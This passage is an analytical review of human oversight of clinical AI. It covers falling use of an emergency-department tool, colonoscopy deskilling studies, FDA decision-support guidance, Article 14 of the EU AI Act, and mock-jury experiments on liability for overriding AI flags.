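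Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If a doctor opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift and the pattern held, they would open it for 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Doctors were failing to open the tool, not dismissing its warnings, so this isn't alert fatigue. They may have been tired, or the department may have been busier later in their shifts.

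Yesil attributes the fall in use from 68% to 30% to tiredness during shifts. But every week of the trial presumably included both early and late hours, so tiredness within a shift can't explain why use declined from week to week. Doctors may have lost interest once the novelty wore off, or decided that the tool wasn't worth the time. They were more likely to open it when they needed a radiology consultation, which suggests they were choosing the cases where they expected it to help.

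In the trial, the tool had no measurable effect on how long patients stayed, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about 9 minutes faster, which could be chance. Rambam hospital in Haifa uses Shaked, apparently the same system. Shaked's developers say it has cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026).

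Running SHAKED in the background, as Penda did with AI Consult, would show its advice to doctors who no longer open the tool. But those doctors might dismiss the pop-ups too, especially at the end of a long shift. Penda could test this by checking whether its clinicians end more visits with a red warning unresolved in the eighth hour of a shift than in the first.

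## Colonoscopy: whether skill declines when AI assists

To override wrong advice, a clinician must be able to judge the case without it. If years of working with AI weaken that ability, clinicians will catch fewer of the AI's errors. Some of the most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.

A hospital could easily overlook such a loss of skill. Suppose 100 growths appear on the screen, and an endoscopist would recognise 80 of them unaided. The software marks 90, and the endoscopist accepts every mark and recognises 8 of the other 10, so together they find 98. If the endoscopist's unaided recognition rate then drops from 80% to 60%, together they still find 96. But when the software is off, the endoscopist now finds 60 instead of 80.

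Deskilling is the loss of an ability the clinician once had. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) distinguishes it from "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never develop the ability. A deskilled doctor may recover the ability with practice, but a never-skilled doctor would have to learn it for the first time. Never-skilling is also harder to detect because there is no earlier performance to compare with, so researchers need a second group of trainees who learned without AI.

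### What the software does and how researchers measure detection

The endoscopist pushes the camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while inspecting the lining. The software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (a growth on the lining). The endoscopist decides whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can't mark a polyp hidden behind a fold, so the endoscopist still has to bring the whole lining into view.

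The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one, and it also depends on the mix of patients.

*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI increased adenoma detection by 20% and reduced the adenoma miss rate by 55%, mainly by finding very small adenomas. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths.

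### The fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so their endoscopists still did about half of their colonoscopies unaided. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

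In the three months or so before AI arrived, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on the AI.

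Three months seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill they were still using on half of their patients. If AI did cause the fall, they may have been paying less attention. Budzyń's team suggests that people who get used to help become less motivated and less focused without it. In that case, extra practice might not help much, but the problem might disappear quickly once the AI was gone.

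The fall may not have harmed many patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was almost unchanged at 0.06 per colonoscopy. The endoscopists found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight afterwards, but these numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The study had no comparison centres without AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the result. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Total workload probably rose less, because screening had stopped. The researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the endoscopists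 were hurrying.

The patients changed too. The endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell by 10 percentage points, detection would fall by about 2 points even if the endoscopists' skill stayed the same. The median age fell from 62 to 59, but the share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38% to 45%. Adjusting for age group and sex hardly changed the estimate. Unrecorded differences are more of a concern, since the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had needed a colonoscopy.

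On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. If the patients from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen on all days, and AI would have offset part of the drop on the days it was used. But the same pattern would appear if the endoscopists had become less careful on all days.

Budzyń's team also concludes that many trials may exaggerate AI's benefit, because they compare AI with unaided colonoscopies by doctors who use AI on other days. This holds only if the endoscopists really did get worse. A trial at these centres after AI arrived would have shown a gain of 2.9 points with AI, even though detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the centres had it.

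Most of the fall came from two centres, where detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. At the other two, it fell by only 0.8 and 3.8 percentage points. The first two had started with the highest rates, and an unusually high rate over a few months is partly due to chance. That could explain why their rates fell the most, but it can't explain the fall in the overall average unless the four centres' combined rate was also high by chance that autumn.

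In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe it as hypothesis-generating, which seems right, and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

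| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Detection did not differ significantly before and after AI in either group. The odds ratio for the experienced endoscopists was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a small decline is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely.

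The results for the less experienced group are harder to interpret. An average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and they would normally have improved in that time, which could hide some deskilling. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen's team suggests that the Polish effect was temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Alternatively, the Polish endoscopists may have mostly missed adenomas smaller than 5 mm, which the Norwegian study would not have counted.

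A Japanese study casts doubt on the first explanation, because its endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, yet their unaided detection did not decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a single hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Endoscopists whose detection rate had been at least 25% before AI was introduced got better at working unaided, while the others showed no significant change.

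*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software and that no beginners took part. It also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists; all 19 were veterans. Three years is enough time for a slow loss of skill to appear, but other improvements at the hospital could conceal it over the same period.

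In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East raised a different worry about the Japanese data, that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial polyps. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team says that unrecorded differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. The cancers averaged 2 cm across, and an endoscopist would not often miss one that size because the AI had drawn a box around something else.

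Henry and East also point to high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, but that evidence is weaker. The published rates are 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts are close, at 79 and 72. The percentages appear to be shares of all adenomas found, so the many small adenomas that AI detects would lower the percentage with AI.

### Whether trainees learn from the boxes

AI might teach trainees what to look for or keep them from learning it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In each endoscopist's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, although many of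 the times were missing. Orzeszko's team thinks that checking frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the AI-trained endoscopists to look more carefully.

This is the opposite of never-skilling, but the result depends on six people who were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If individual endoscopists typically differ from the average by 5 points, two groups of three will often differ by 4 or 5 points by chance. The paper's confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points doesn't account for this variation, because it treats the 6,000 patients as if their endoscopist made no difference.

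There is also some evidence from surgery that AI can teach. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, a study of robot-assisted suturing, software showed learners the path an expert's instruments would take. The learners later outperformed a control group in sessions without the guidance. But that software demonstrates how to do the task, while colonoscopy software draws a box around a suspected polyp without explaining why. The fall in red alerts at Penda's clinics in Kenya may also reflect learning, or clinicians may only have started writing notes that suited the software.

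### Unaided practice, training and monitoring

In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of skill is acceptable. If software reliably takes over part of a task, doctors can give more attention to the rest, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They compare this to using calculators and autopilot. But they say hospitals would have to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off.

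The Polish endoscopists already examined about half of their patients without AI, and detection fell among those patients. The Japanese endoscopists had a similar arrangement, and their unaided detection did not fall. Neither study set out to test whether unaided work protects skill, but together they give little reason to think that scheduling it is enough. If AI finds adenomas that doctors miss, scheduling unaided work also deprives some patients of that benefit, a problem that practising in simulation avoids.

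The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy holds that anyone using AI needs basic competence in standard endoscopy, but it makes no recommendation about when trainees should start using AI, because there is too little evidence (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*). The Norwegian study can't settle whether trainees should learn without AI first as a precaution, since even its less experienced endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand. Orzeszko's small study, if anything, favours starting with AI early.

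The society also wants hospitals to monitor detection before, during and after they introduce AI, and to consider withdrawing the software if performance falls. All of its recommendations are expert opinion, because the group found no prospective studies to base them on. Van de Sande's team adds that hospitals should track performance with and without AI separately, because figures from AI-assisted work can hide a large loss of unaided skill, as in the example of the 98 and 96 growths.

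Monitoring individual endoscopists would be slow. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from each endoscopist before AI was introduced, and another 820 after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A hospital could pool the results of all its endoscopists, but it would then miss a sharp decline in one endoscopist's skill if the others didn't decline.

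Each endoscopist could also review the same set of recorded colonoscopies every year with the AI off. This would remove the differences between patients that make the Polish result hard to interpret, and no patient would have to be examined without AI. It would test whether endoscopists still recognise a polyp on the screen, but not whether they still look behind the folds or how carefully they search at the end of a long list of patients.

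## The clinician as safeguard: FDA guidance, EU law and mock juries

American and European law both treat the clinician as a safeguard against bad software. In the United States, some CDS is not regulated as a medical device, partly because clinicians can check its recommendations. The European Union's AI Act will require many medical AI systems to let people override them. If a clinician overrides the software and is wrong, a jury may have to decide whether the override was negligent.

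### Four conditions for escaping regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including much medical software, and many devices need its permission before they go on sale. In 2016 Congress exempted CDS that meets all of four criteria, which current FDA guidance sets out:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
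2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a practice guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not a patient, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Under the first criterion, software that marks mammograms, chest X-rays or colonoscopy video is always a device. This is slightly odd because software that proposes diagnoses from symptoms may be exempt, even though a doctor can check a marked region more easily than a proposed diagnosis. The FDA's examples of exempt software include drug-interaction and allergy alerts, provided they meet the fourth criterion.

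The fourth criterion matters most for safety, because the clinician's review replaces the regulator's. The FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show any gaps in the patient's data.

One FDA example shows how much information the agency may expect a program to provide. The program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The doctor knows which patients it is for and what information it uses, and has time to read the studies. The FDA still considers the program a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

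Providing the reports might qualify the software for the exemption, but few doctors would read them between patients, and heat maps did little to help clinicians reject a biased model's predictions. The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, so software can meet it even if clinicians rarely do it.

The guidance says that developers may need to test this with users. But at a town hall in March 2026, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would be enough (transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A developer can therefore claim the exemption without measuring how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

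### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026. The four criteria come from the law and stayed the same, but the FDA changed how it interprets them. Despite its title, Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is a transcript of the 2022 version.

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software for time-critical decisions | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4 |
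| Automation bias | A factor in criteria 3 and 4 | A factor in criterion 4 |
| A single specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Fails criterion 3, but the FDA won't enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a particular disease | Fails criterion 3 | Same leniency as for a single recommendation |

Law firms have given conflicting accounts of the first two rows. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the FDA removed automation bias and time pressure as factors, which would let more software escape regulation. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says software for time-critical decisions is still a device.

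AGG is right, because the FDA removed both factors from its discussion of the third criterion but kept them in the fourth, and software has to meet all four criteria. The FDA may have added to the confusion by leaving stray references to time-critical decisions in its 6 January text. It deleted them in a corrected version on 29 January.

Sepsis alerts therefore remain on the FDA's list of devices, partly because clinicians must act on them quickly. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is also a device, but software that predicts longer-term risk from the same data can qualify for the new leniency. Deoras said at the town hall that not every 24-hour prediction fails the fourth criterion, so developers of short-term predictions can't be sure whether their software counts as a device.

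Moving time pressure to the fourth criterion probably makes the FDA's position easier to defend legally. Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, complained in BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* that the FDA had added time-critical decisions to the definition of a device with no basis in the law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports similar criticism from others, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee. The law doesn't mention urgency, but it requires that clinicians be able to review a recommendation independently, which they can't do without enough time.

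Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the revisions incremental. That description fits the treatment of urgency, but the leniency towards single recommendations is a bigger change. In 2022 the FDA argued that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list, because users tend to accept a single answer without considering other information. The FDA's 2026 guidance drops this argument.

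The evidence for the old argument is mixed. Goddard's review found that giving people information seemed safer than telling them what to do. But in the sepsis vignette study, physicians chose the best treatment more often with a single recommendation than with several options, even though the recommendation was usually not optimal. A developer could also have met the 2022 rule by adding inferior options, without helping clinicians. Relaxing the rule was therefore reasonable.

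The weak point is the condition that only one option is clinically appropriate. The developer first decides whether a case meets it, and if the developer is wrong, the doctor sees no alternative on the screen. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. For many infections, more than one antibiotic would be reasonable, so the FDA may be interpreting the condition loosely.

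### The discussion paper on generative AI

A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit the four criteria well. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that a doctor can describe a patient to one and get a single diagnosis, which may fail the third criterion. Deoras said software based on an LLM can meet the fourth if it lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Citing sources may not be enough, since most physicians in the dermatology study who gave up a correct answer thought a cited source supported the model's wrong one.

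MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. However, 81% of physicians in a survey described by the American Medical Association (2026) said they use AI in their practices, most commonly to summarise research and write clinical notes. A chatbot that summarises research can usually also suggest a diagnosis.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA proposes rating risk on two scales, one for what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and one for how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The FDA also proposes testing such software for competence, an approach inspired by how clinicians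 earn their credentials.

The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and it doesn't specify which uses of generative AI make software a device. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance came years later. Until the FDA settles this question, a company selling a diagnostic chatbot to doctors has to rely largely on the January guidance.

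Neither scale covers how likely the user is to notice a mistake, but the paper suggests that tools for patients may need tighter controls than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The same argument applies among clinicians. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were much worse at resisting wrong suggestions than very experienced ones, so a tool may need tighter controls when trainees use it.

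The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors the product closely afterwards. For this to work, the manufacturer would have to monitor more than the number of overrides.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight one of the requirements for AI regulated as high-risk. In the US, by contrast, software can fall outside regulation if clinicians are able to review its recommendations.

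Under the EU AI Act, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. This covers most AI that informs diagnosis or treatment. Traditional drug alerts probably fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

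- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely.

The manufacturer either builds in the necessary oversight measures or specifies them for the hospital to carry out. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

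These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set the date at 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves it to 2 August 2028. A revision of medical device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025 could make a much bigger difference. It would move medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 doesn't apply directly, and any equivalent requirements would have to come through medical device law.

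Article 14 is stricter about AI that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require a second person to check medical AI, although many breast screening programmes have long used two readers.

### Whether a right to override is an effective check

In the formula for the combined accuracy of clinician and AI, r is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the clinician still ends up right. If clinicians could not override the AI, r would be close to zero. Letting them override it makes a higher r possible, but how high depends on how often they notice the mistake and act on it.

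Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a woman on dialysis, managed both, but the patient got a better treatment only because a physician overheard the argument. A nurse who was busier, newer or more afraid of the charge nurse would have had the same right to object but might not have used it.

The EU's requirement that overseers have authority could help in such cases, but hospitals can weaken it. Penda's clinics in Kenya let clinicians ignore any red alert, then ranked the clinicians by how many they left unresolved. A hospital with a similar ranking could satisfy the wording of Article 14 while discouraging the overrides that the article protects.

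Making clinicians aware of automation bias is unlikely to achieve much by itself. Planted errors still misled the physicians in Lahore after their training, and a mild warning made no difference in the experiments on older mammography software. A paragraph about automation bias in a manufacturer's manual is unlikely to do more than that warning did.

More overrides are not necessarily better, because clinicians will sometimes reject correct advice. Regulators would need to know both how often clinicians reject incorrect advice and how often they reject correct advice.

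Manufacturers could measure both rates before selling a product. Dratsch's experiment used only 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. A manufacturer could run a similar test and add a group without the software, to show whether clinicians catch fewer problems when they use it. Such tests can't reproduce a busy ward, and they include far more errors than clinicians normally see. But they would give a regulator better evidence than a statement that clinicians can override the software.

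The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives European regulators a reason to ask for such tests. The Act also sets requirements for accuracy and risk management, so the override is one safeguard among several. In the US, the FDA doesn't assess the accuracy of exempt software. Unless the hospital tests it, the clinician's review may be the only check.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

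Clinicians may hesitate to override software if they expect a court to hold it against them. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how potential jurors would react.

The team asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist accused of missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In different versions of the case, the radiologist had worked without AI, the AI had also missed the abnormality, or the AI had found it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

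When the AI found the abnormality but the radiologist missed it, participants sided with the patient in 72.9% of responses about the brain bleed and 78.7% about the lung cancer. They judged the radiologist less harshly when the AI also missed it. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

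The jurors' harsher judgement may be fair. A radiologist who has seen a correct flag has more information than one who worked alone, and a careful radiologist would look again. But dismissing a flag is much harder to defend when nine in ten of the software's flags are right than when only one in ten is.

This is probably why the error rate mattered. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors who learned the AI's error rate were less inclined to judge the radiologist more severely for disagreeing with it. The relevant rate is the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's flags that are wrong. In the German screening study, only about 1 safety-net alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. A juror who doesn't know this may assume that alerts are nearly always right, especially because the alert in the court case was correct.

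The experiment is limited, as mock trials usually are, because participants read a short summary, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. The radiologist had missed something in every version of the story, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and put a healthy patient through a biopsy. But Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the team, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such findings can help hospitals decide whether to settle a case.

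### Reading the scan twice

The team's next experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), tested whether jurors also care how the radiologist used the AI. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old whose radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged on a CT scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available; in the other, the radiologist read it first without the result and then again with it.

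Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53% after two readings. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

The second reading did not help the patient in the story, because the radiologist made the same mistake both times. Jurors may have taken the extra reading as a sign of care, which is reasonable if reading twice usually prevents mistakes. The mammography studies give some reason to think that forming an opinion before seeing the AI's marks helps. But in Everett and colleagues' trial of chatbot advice, physicians who gave their own answer first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first.

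A hospital could therefore adopt double reading mainly because it looks good in court. For an emergency brain scan, the extra minutes might be worth it anyway. In mammography, reading every image twice could use up much of the time AI saves. Radiologists who expect a second look may also hurry through the first.

### How liability may change what doctors do

A doctor who disagrees with a flag can usually order another test. For the patient's sake, the test is worth doing if

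p·H > C

where p is the chance that the flag is right, H is the harm from missing the condition, and C is the harm and cost of the test. If H is 50 times C, the doctor should order the test when p is above 2%.

Fear of a lawsuit adds the doctor's own expected loss, L, to the left-hand side:

p·(H + L) > C

If L is as large as H, the threshold drops to 1%. Patients whose chance of having the condition is between 1% and 2% then get a test that costs more than it is worth to them. If a correct flag makes the doctor more likely to lose in court, L rises and the threshold falls further. The doctor bears little of the cost of the extra tests, and so has little reason to raise the threshold.

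Liability could also make doctors too trusting when the AI finds nothing. Jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who missed something that the AI had also missed, so a radiologist has less to fear from accepting an all-clear. Radiologists may therefore search less thoroughly once the AI has cleared an image. Few are likely to deliberately ignore a suspicious shadow, since they can protect themselves by ordering a scan.

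Nobody has shown how large these effects are. Bernstein's team measured jurors' opinions rather than doctors' behavior. Wilson and colleagues couldn't test their suggestion that fear of lawsuits made doctors act on kidney alerts. Nothing clearly links the extra CT scans in the Turkish survey to liability.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

On 9 November 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy to campaign for laws that free doctors of liability for rejecting an AI tool's advice or not using the tool. Under the policy, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable, not the physician, if a defective AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

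The best argument for the proposal is that a right to override means little if doctors risk liability by using it. A doctor who expects to lose in court after dismissing a correct flag will find it hard to dismiss false ones. Physicians also often can't see how a model reached its answer and may have had no say in whether their hospital bought it. In the AMA's survey, clear rules on liability ranked highest among the regulatory measures that would build physicians' trust in AI.

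But a broad shield would protect careless overrides as well as careful ones. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers thought clinicians were rarely justified in completely ignoring a red alert. Most of those decisions probably did no serious harm, but a patient who was harmed would have a reasonable complaint.

The two halves of the proposal could also leave some patients with nobody to sue. In Bernstein's case, the AI correctly flagged the brain bleed, but the radiologist dismissed the finding. The product was not defective, so the vendor would owe nothing, and the shield would protect the radiologist. The patient could be left with permanent brain damage and no compensation, unless the hospital was at fault in some other way.

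The proposal also fits poorly with the AMA's own framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions, published a month earlier. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A radiologist who sees a correct flag and has the final say ranks high on most of these criteria.

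Making vendors liable for defective products is easier to defend but would be hard to apply to a single wrong answer. A sepsis alert with a PPV of 14% is wrong 86% of the time even when it works as designed. Vendors worried about lawsuits might also lower their alert thresholds to avoid missing cases, as developers of drug alerts already have reason to do, and clinicians would get more false alarms.

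A narrower law could keep the ordinary standard, under which a doctor is liable for acting as no reasonable doctor would, and say that disagreeing with an AI is not negligent in itself. Courts could also let jurors hear how often the AI's flags are wrong, since jurors in the experiment judged the doctor less harshly when they were told this. The figure should come from the hospital where the patient was treated. Epic's first sepsis model performed much worse at Michigan than Epic had reported, so a jury that heard only Epic's figures could have blamed a doctor who had good reason to distrust an alert.
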